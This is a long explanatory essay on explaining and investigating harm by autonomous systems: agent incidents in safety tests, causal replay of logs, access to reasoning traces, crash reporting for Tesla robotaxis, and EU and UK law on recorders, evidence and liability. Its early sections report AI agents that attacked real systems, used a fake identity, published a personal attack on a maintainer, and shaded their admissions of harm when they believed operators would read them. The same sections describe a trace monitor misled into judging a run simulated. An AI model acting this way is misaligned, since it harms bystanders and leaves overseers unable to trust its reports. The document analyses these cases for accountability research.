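| Just after the second compaction, around action 1,690 | About 40% |

Someone who questioned the agent only at the moment of publication would have concluded that it didn't know it might be causing harm, even though its answer to an earlier question would have suggested that it did.

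Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question was presented as a private note that the test's operators would not read, doing so in 27 per cent of answers, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. When it conceded a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it withdrew the concession in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7 per cent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2 per cent or less without any new evidence.

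An agent's account of its own behaviour can also include ideas that had no visible role in that behaviour. In AISI's 100 scenarios, only 2 per cent of runs had traces in which Mythos 5 considered that its conduct might be under test. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers described such a test. Mythos 5 may have suspected a test during the run without recording it in the trace, or the question may have prompted the suspicion, and its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

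Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. These gave weak signs that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, but the tools can produce false descriptions. Anthropic still trusts reading traces and questioning the model most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the results. That trust is reasonable when choosing what to test, but comparing edited replays gives stronger evidence of what caused the harm, because it doesn't depend on the model describing itself correctly.

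### What a log needs for finding the cause

These replays measured how often a model does something, not what caused one particular run. In another incident in Anthropic's September assessment, an internal research model stopped its attack immediately after realising that the target was real. That realisation may not explain why it stopped, because the model usually kept attacking when the researchers reran it from points in the same transcript. Anthropic concluded that stopping may have been luck.

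To investigate a single run, one would like to change one step and keep everything else as it was. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows why an ordinary log doesn't allow this. He works through an invented agent that takes four steps: an irrelevant one, a lookup, another irrelevant one, and an action. The lookup and the action each come out as 0 or 1. The action copies the lookup's result nine times out of ten and does the opposite otherwise, and the outcome is

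outcome = ½ × lookup + ½ × action.

In the recorded run, both are 1, so the outcome is 1. An investigator redraws one step at random, lets the agent continue from there, and calculates the average change in the outcome. The later steps can use new random numbers or reuse those from the recorded run.

| Step redrawn | New random numbers afterwards | Recorded random numbers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
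| First irrelevant step | −0.5 | 0 |
| Lookup | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second irrelevant step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Action | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random numbers, the first irrelevant step appears to matter as much as the lookup, because every step after it runs again. That includes the lookup, which now comes out as 0 half the time. Reusing the recorded random numbers removes this false result, so the log has to include them.

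Even then, a step that scores zero isn't necessarily harmless. In about one run in ten, the action does the opposite of the lookup, and the outcome is ½ regardless of what the lookup finds. Redrawing the lookup then changes nothing, because its direct effect and its effect through the action cancel out. If the investigator also holds the action fixed, the lookup's direct effect of 0.25 shows up.

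Mahale proved these results for a toy example and planned a test on a real system but did not run it. Real agents would be harder to replay. He notes that saving the random seed may not be enough, because a model's output can also depend on how the server groups requests. The complaints agent's log entry, "complaint 3108 deleted", would show the woman that the company had received her complaint, but it would not identify the step that led to its deletion.

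### Delays in finding and reporting incidents

A delivery robot is visibly a robot, but the software maintainer saw what looked like several human contributors. An agent with a fake identity does not meet even the lowest level of transparency for bystanders in IEEE 7001. The people it affects may not know there is an operator to ask.

They then depend on the operator to notice. AISI discovered its incident within days, on 28 July, because data was leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor. It has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

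In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems during a test. Anthropic missed the incident when it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in July, and found it only in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It says it has notified everyone affected.

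Even a small incident can do harm if nobody explains it for weeks. For example, an agent might send a false tip about a murder to a police website, and its operator might not find out until weeks later. Until then, the police may not know that software invented the tip. If it names an innocent person, the police could arrest them before anyone explains the error.

Sometimes an agent gives its account in public without being asked. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to try to change his mind. He could respond to the attack, but to find out why the agent wrote it, he would have needed records held by whoever was running it.

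### Who can read the reasoning

Developers have the widest access. Anthropic could read its models' full traces, rerun them from any point and examine their internal activity.

Outside evaluators can get much of this by agreement. AISI had the full reasoning of every model it analysed, including OpenAI's. For Mythos 5 and Opus 5, it ran most of its 100-scenario test with summarised reasoning and used those runs only to count what the models did. It ran each scenario once more with the full reasoning to study why the models acted as they did. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

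Paying customers generally see less of a model's reasoning than its developer does. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary written by the model and kept the raw reasoning trace private. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, since a rival could train its own model on full traces, and the option of monitoring the traces. The argument about monitoring is that a company has to make raw reasoning presentable if it shows it to customers, and training a model to write presentable reasoning could teach it to hide the thoughts that monitoring is meant to catch. Anthropic introduced summaries of long traces with its Claude 4 models in May 2025 and let customers who needed the full text apply for it.

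These reasons are serious, but customers are still in a weak position after an incident. If the delivery company's agent deletes a complaint, the company may have only a summary of the agent's reasoning, written by a model that could have obscured the important sentence. The woman who complained has no right to see even that summary unless the law or the company gives her that right.

Affected outsiders mostly have to rely on what investigators publish. AISI released short excerpts from the traces, with names and other identifying details removed. Only a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could work with the unredacted transcripts. The redactions protect the maintainer as well as the institutions, but they also prevent readers from checking whether the excerpts are typical. Anthropic did publish the transcript of its own most serious incident.

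Both organisations also had a stake in the explanation, because Anthropic made the model and AISI chose to connect it to the internet. AISI acknowledged in August that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, but its October paper deliberately covers only the model's part. The agent could not have contacted the maintainer without the internet connection, so AISI's decision was a but-for cause of the contact, as was the model's conduct. METR is also reviewing AISI's transcripts, which makes the maintainer more likely to get an account from a party with less at stake.

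Wider access to reasoning traces would not have caught every incident. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads traces after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed Mythos 5's malicious software, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. A customer or a judge who read the same trace without the action log could easily make the same mistake.

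## Who can obtain the records and explanations

AISI and Anthropic chose to publish what they learned about their agents. A company that doesn't want to publish usually releases its records only when a law or a court requires it to, and under most of these laws the records go to a regulator. How much the woman with the broken wrist could obtain depends on where she lives, whether the law treats the robot as a vehicle, and when the company put it into service.

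### The US crash-reporting order

In the United States, the main rule is Standing General Order 2021-01 from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA says that before the order, its sources of timely crash reports were limited and varied between manufacturers. The order applies to named companies. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving themselves, as in a robotaxi, and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot.

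PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* summarises which crashes a company must report within five days of learning of them. The system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, and the crash must have had a serious result, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated airbag. Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist also counts. NHTSA collects reports of other crashes involving automated driving systems once a month. According to NHTSA, the current version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025. In May 2026, the regulator sought approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years.

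Each report is a form that includes the company's short narrative of the crash. The form also shows whether the company holds other records, such as video, but the company doesn't have to attach them. Only the narrative comes close to an explanation, and the order doesn't require it to give a cause.

The five-day limit is weaker than it looks, because it starts only when the company learns of the crash. In August 2025, the regulator opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla when it had first learned of each crash, and whether system outages or faulty communication modules in the cars had kept it from learning sooner. Failing to answer could cost Tesla up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million. In a letter published by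 the U.S. Senate (2026) in June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal added that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data. A company may therefore take longest to learn of the worst crashes.

The order covers motor vehicles on public roads, so the delivery company would not have to report the swerve on the pavement at all.

### Tesla's robotaxi narratives

Companies may ask the regulator to keep three parts of a report from the public as confidential business information: the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was operating in the conditions its maker designed it for (Consumer Reports, *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension*, 2026). The regulator still receives the full report.

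For nearly a year, Tesla withheld the narrative of every robotaxi crash, while Waymo, Zoox and the other robotaxi companies published theirs. Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to judge its progress, which would harm it financially. In May 2026, it released all 17 narratives it had filed, covering crashes in Austin, Texas, between July 2025 and March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarises each one, and they fall into five groups.

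| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or moving slowly | 8 |
| The Tesla hit a stationary object while its software was driving | 5 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into an obstacle | 2 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 |
| The Tesla punctured a tyre and touched a kerb while pulling over | 1 |

Secrecy had made Tesla look worse in one respect, because readers who saw only the number of crashes could not tell that other people had caused many of them. In one case, a cycle rickshaw clipped the mirror of a Tesla waiting at a red light. The only person who went to hospital was a safety monitor who reported pain after an SUV rear-ended the Tesla.

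Secrecy had also hidden the two crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped at the side of the street and did not move on, so the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took over and drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote operator drove a robotaxi into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* points out that remote staff at other companies typically advise the driving software rather than drive the cars themselves.

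The public record listed the automated system as engaged in both cases. Without the narratives, anyone studying the crashes would have looked for a fault in the car's vision or planning, when the more useful questions were how well the remote operator could see and how quickly the car responded to commands.

However, the narratives rarely explain what caused a crash. One describes a car reversing out of a blocked alley and touching a wooden pole, but doesn't explain whether the software failed to detect the pole or misjudged the distance. Tesla also wrote the narratives itself, and readers have no video to check them against. A published narrative can omit the most important fact. Cruise's first written reports to the same regulator left out that its car had dragged a woman along the road.

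Tesla has released at least one narrative since then. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 summary in which a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later said they had sought medical care.

### Driver-assistance crashes

Tesla has not been as open about Autopilot and its more advanced driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated on 15 October 2026, reports that Tesla has blacked out the narrative in 99.9 per cent of its driver-assistance reports. Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the system was meant to work on the road where the crash happened. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no narratives.

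Tesla files about 85 per cent of the industry's driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 so far, probably in part because its customers drive more miles with such systems than other companies' customers do. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that journalists had identified further deaths in crashes whose records were redacted.

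The journalists do this by matching the details still visible, such as the city, time, model and speed, with local news. In Moraine, Ohio, news outlets reported that "a sedan" had killed a motorcyclist. The matching federal report lists a Tesla Model X with driver assistance on and shows that Tesla has video of the crash. Before the journalists made this match, the motorcyclist's family may have had no reason to ask Tesla for anything.

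Such a match shows that the system was on shortly before the crash, but not that it caused the crash. The field that would show whether a car was using Full Self-Driving is blacked out, so Electrek infers from a turn or a stop sign that it probably was. If that inference is wrong, Tesla could correct it by publishing the field.

### Whether companies should be able to withhold narratives

Tesla's commercial argument has some merit. A rival with access to every narrative and its software version could work out which situations each release handled badly and how fast Tesla was fixing them.

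Privacy is another reason for caution, since the journalists' success shows how easily someone who died can be identified from a few details. A company may also write more frankly for the regulator's engineers than for reporters and opposing lawyers, much as mechanics speak more freely to aviation investigators who can't punish them.

Published crash counts can also mislead. The regulator doesn't collect the number of vehicles each company runs or how far they drive, so the company with the largest fleet may look like the most dangerous. The regulator describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. The senators want it to collect data on mileage, near-misses, and cases where a stopped vehicle blocks an ambulance.

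But crash counts are often misleading without the narratives, as Tesla's robotaxi reports showed. Competitors publish their narratives and remain in business, and a rival would probably learn little from reading that a bus scraped a robotaxi waiting at a red light. Tesla has a much stronger argument for withholding the software version, although researchers would need it to tell whether an update had fixed a fault. Publishing the narratives with personal details removed, and the software version after a delay, would address most of the concerns on both sides.

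The regulator appears to have the power to impose something like this. According to the senators, who cite its website, its chief counsel decides whether redacted information qualifies as confidential. They asked why the regulator lets Tesla withhold so much. Public opinion is less clear. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites a January 2026 survey in which 89 per cent of Americans wanted companies to be required to report self-driving crashes to regulators, which Tesla already does.

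### Data recorders in cars

Unlike the American order, which requires a report, UN and EU rules require recording in the car. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has had to carry an event data recorder, which stores measurements from just before, during and just after a crash. UN Regulation 160 sets the technical details. The recorder keeps about five seconds of data from before the impact, including the car's speed and whether the driver was braking.

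This recorder was designed for collisions between vehicles and may miss collisions with bystanders. It starts saving data when an airbag inflates or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. A heavy car that hits a pedestrian may not slow down that sharply, so the recorder may save nothing unless the impact sets off a pedestrian safety device, such as a pop-up bonnet.

Cars that can drive themselves on motorways need an additional recorder under UN Regulation 157. It stores when the automated system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. These records show whether the person or the software was driving, which often decides who is liable. But the recorder gives times only to the nearest second and stores no camera images or reasons for the system's actions, so nobody could use it to replay a decision.

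EU law gives national authorities access to data from event data recorders for accident research and analysis, but the recorders may not store anything that identifies the car or its owner. National and regional law governs access to the recorder required by UN Regulation 157. Neither rule gives an injured person a right to the data or to an explanation of it, and neither covers robots that travel on the pavement.

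### Britain's inspectors

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to the aviation model. It lets the government appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. The inspectors can enter premises, take evidence and require people to answer questions. Their job is to find out how to reduce the risk of harm, not to establish blame or liability. The Act also lets ministers require companies to collect information and share it with the regulator.

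They would provide the independent investigators that Winfield and colleagues found missing in 2020, but only for authorised vehicles, which excludes ordinary delivery robots. The government planned to allow permits for pilot services from spring 2026 and bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

While lawmakers were still preparing the scheme, the National Physical Laboratory advised the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, that automated systems should be "available, and able, to be interrogated post-incident" (quoted by Omeiza and Kunze in *Explainability*). It also wanted the systems' decisions to be explainable and companies to store key data from before, during and after an accident. These recommendations went further than the Act, which gives an injured person no right to question the system or to receive its maker's explanation.

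A person injured by a self-driving vehicle may not need an explanation to get compensation. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer compensates people hurt in an accident that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to prove what the software did wrong. This spares her an expensive dispute about causes, but she may never learn why the accident happened.

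### The EU AI Act

Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act gives the person affected a right to an explanation. The right is narrow, and a July 2026 law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, has delayed many of the duties that would support it. The regulation deals separately with two groups of high-risk systems: sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing creditworthiness, and AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

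The July law also moved machinery, including the delivery robot, out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. The list of articles that these requirements must reflect, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, does not include the right to an explanation.

| Article | Duty | Uses in Annex III | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
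| 12 | The provider must build the system to log events automatically | From 2 December 2027 | New machinery rules, due by 2 August 2028 |
| 73 | The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them | Arguably since 2 August 2026 | New machinery rules, due by 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | The organisation using the system must explain certain decisions to the people affected | Arguably since 2 August 2026 | None planned |

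It is unclear whether Articles 73 and 86 already apply. Mahale reads them as in force because the July law didn't postpone their chapter. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2027 as the start of the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III and doesn't mention an earlier date for these two articles.

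If Mahale is right, when a bank uses an AI agent to turn down a loan, the applicant can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The bank must provide this explanation, even though the company that built the agent may be the only one able to trace how it reached its output. The bank could probably comply by stating that the agent produced a risk score, that an employee relied on it, and that the applicant's income was too low. This would not establish whether income lowered the score.

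The logs may not settle the matter either. According to Mahale, Article 12 sets no minimum content for them, except for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The EU has asked its standards bodies to specify the details, but its request only refers them back to Article 12. A draft standard on logging was open for comment until August 2026 and may be more specific. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months and the technical documentation for ten years, so the general description of a system may outlast the record of any one decision by more than nine years.

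Article 73 serves investigators better. A provider generally has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the causes. A company that retrained its vision model the morning after an accident could break this rule. But the report goes to the authorities, and the article doesn't entitle the victim to a copy.

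Regulators have gained stronger powers over some software agents. If the same company makes both an agent and the general-purpose model behind it, the EU's AI Office can order the company to keep its data, provide access to the system and explain it. The person whose complaint an agent deleted has no comparable power. A company that withholds information from an investigation risks a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

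For the delivery robot, the machinery rules will matter sooner than the AI Act. They apply from 20 January 2027 and require some autonomous machines whose behaviour evolves through learning to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Companies must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years. An investigator could use the log to identify which version to replay, but it doesn't include a copy of the software. Only national authorities can ask for these records, and only to check that the machine meets the rules.

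Under European and British data protection law, the woman can simply ask the company for the personal data it holds about her, including any video in which she is recognisable. The company normally has a month to reply and may blur other people in the video. The video might show the puddle, but not how the software interpreted it.

### Evidence in a European product claim

If she sues, she can get much more. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Robots already in service before then stay under the 1985 directive, which left the disclosure of evidence to national courts. People injured by two identical robots could therefore have different rights.

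Under the new directive, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Medical records, a witness and a photograph of the pavement might be enough. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. Where appropriate, it can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, so that the claimant doesn't have to rely on thousands of lines of sensor data.

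If the company fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise. This gives the company a much stronger incentive to disclose than Tesla had in Florida, where the judge ordered it only to pay the cost of recovering the missing data. The court also presumes a defect, or its role in the injury, if the claimant shows that it is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

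These presumptions partly replace explanations. The woman could win because the company had lost its log, and still not know why the robot swerved. The directive covers claims against manufacturers and certain other businesses in the supply chain, so if the delivery company bought its robots from someone else and merely ran them carelessly, she would have to sue it under ordinary national law. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

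### What lawyers need from an explanation

An explanation that satisfies an engineer may not help a court. *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, by Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, starts from what a claimant has to prove. A claimant must show that a defect caused the harm when suing a manufacturer, and usually that carelessness caused it when suing a user.

For the delivery robot, the statement "the software mistook a reflection for a dog" would help to establish the cause of the accident, but it would not establish a defect, because even a well-designed robot might occasionally make such a mistake. To decide whether the robot was defective, the court might also need to know how often the company's other robots swerve at reflections, and whether the company trained and tested them on wet pavements. A replay of a single accident could not supply these facts,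 because they concern the whole fleet and the design process.

Courts also need what Buiten and colleagues call second-order explanations, meaning evidence of the information the system gave people before and during the event. If a remote operator failed to stop the robot, the court would want to know whether her screen had displayed a warning, how clear it was, and how much time she had left to act. A concurrent explanation can become evidence months later even if it was wrong about the cause. For example, a false "Path clear" message on the operator's screen would help to show why she did nothing.

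A court can sometimes decide a case without a detailed account of what happened inside the machine. Buiten and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to ask whether the company marketed the system responsibly and tested it for the places where it operated. They would make companies explain what they did about AI's unpredictability, and would not let them escape liability by pleading that nobody understands it. They also raise the possibility that a product could count as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have been easier to explain. That would give manufacturers a reason to build explainable robots, but courts would have to avoid favouring a system that is easier to explain over one that has fewer accidents.

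All of this assumes that the claimant knows an autonomous system was involved. The motorcyclist's family in Ohio might not have got that far.

### A robot's self-account as evidence

The woman's lawyer might want the court to hear the robot's own explanation of why it swerved. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues explain in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* that a robot can't testify, because the law doesn't regard it as a person. A court might still accept the robot's explanation as evidence, as another way of presenting the robot's stored data. The judge would then have to decide how reliable the explanation is.

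There are good reasons to doubt a robot's account of itself. The account may not reflect how the robot actually decided, as the experiments with software agents showed. The company may also have designed the explanation feature for another purpose, such as reassuring customers. Salvini and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that sets its drowsiness alarm to go off at the slightest sign of tiredness, partly to limit its own liability. In court, that alarm could make an alert driver seem drowsy.

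A judge who knows little about AI may trust the robot too much, since people know that human witnesses lie and forget but tend to regard machines as accurate. English law makes this worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. That presumption helped to convict hundreds of British sub-postmasters using evidence from faulty accounting software.

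A lawyer can cross-examine a human witness, but to challenge a robot's account she needs an expert on that system. Such experts are expensive, and with some systems even they can't explain a decision without the manufacturer's help. In those cases, a claimant who sues the manufacturer needs its help to test the evidence it presents.

A court could reduce this dependence by appointing its own expert and ordering the company to supply a sealed copy of the software with the recorded inputs. The expert could then replay the swerve and compare the result with the robot's answer. If the two disagreed, the court should believe the replay. Otherwise, the answer would be a convenient summary of what the replay had already shown.

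Human witnesses can be a difficult source because they may attribute feelings or motives to a robot. Investigators interviewed by Salvini and colleagues said that people describe social robots as they would a person or an animal, for instance as shy. If a bystander tells a court that a delivery robot "wanted to get past", her account of how it moved may be excellent evidence, but she added the motive herself.

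### The Molly problem

A robot accident may have no human witnesses. In a thought experiment called the Molly problem, a self-driving car with nobody inside hits a young girl who is crossing the road alone, and no one sees it happen. A group at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, surveyed people about what they would expect of the car.

Respondents expected the vehicle to realise that it had hit someone, stop, warn other road users and call for help. Most also wanted it to store data for reconstructing the crash, such as the time and place, whether and when it had recognised a human, and whether it had tried to avoid the person. Salvini and colleagues report that 73 per cent expected the authorities to ban driving software that can't recall such facts, while 12 per cent did not and 15 per cent were unsure.

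The survey was open to anyone online, so its respondents were probably more interested in the subject than the average person, and the percentages may not hold for the general public. A story about a named child is also likely to produce stricter answers than a neutral question would. The respondents asked mainly for records, and those records could include every fact on their list without giving Molly's parents a reason for what happened.

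Few of the laws described here would guarantee the parents even those facts. The table shows what each group can typically get now. "Europe" includes Britain, and the operator is the company that runs the system.

| Group | During operation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Spoken or displayed messages, if the company provides them, which they can compare with the view outside | The company's account; in Europe, their own personal data; more evidence if they sue |
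| Bystander | Movement, lights and sounds, but rarely a reason | In Europe, their own personal data; any published crash report; more evidence if they sue |
| Operator | Live video, alerts and status reports | Every record it has kept, and a replay if it has the software or the manufacturer's help |
| Investigator | Usually nothing | Records and interviews, through legal powers or the company's consent; a replay if the software still exists |
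| Court | Nothing | Whatever evidence it orders the parties to disclose, and experts to interpret and test it |
| Public | Only what bystanders can see | The unredacted parts of US crash reports, published investigations, and evidence from open trials |
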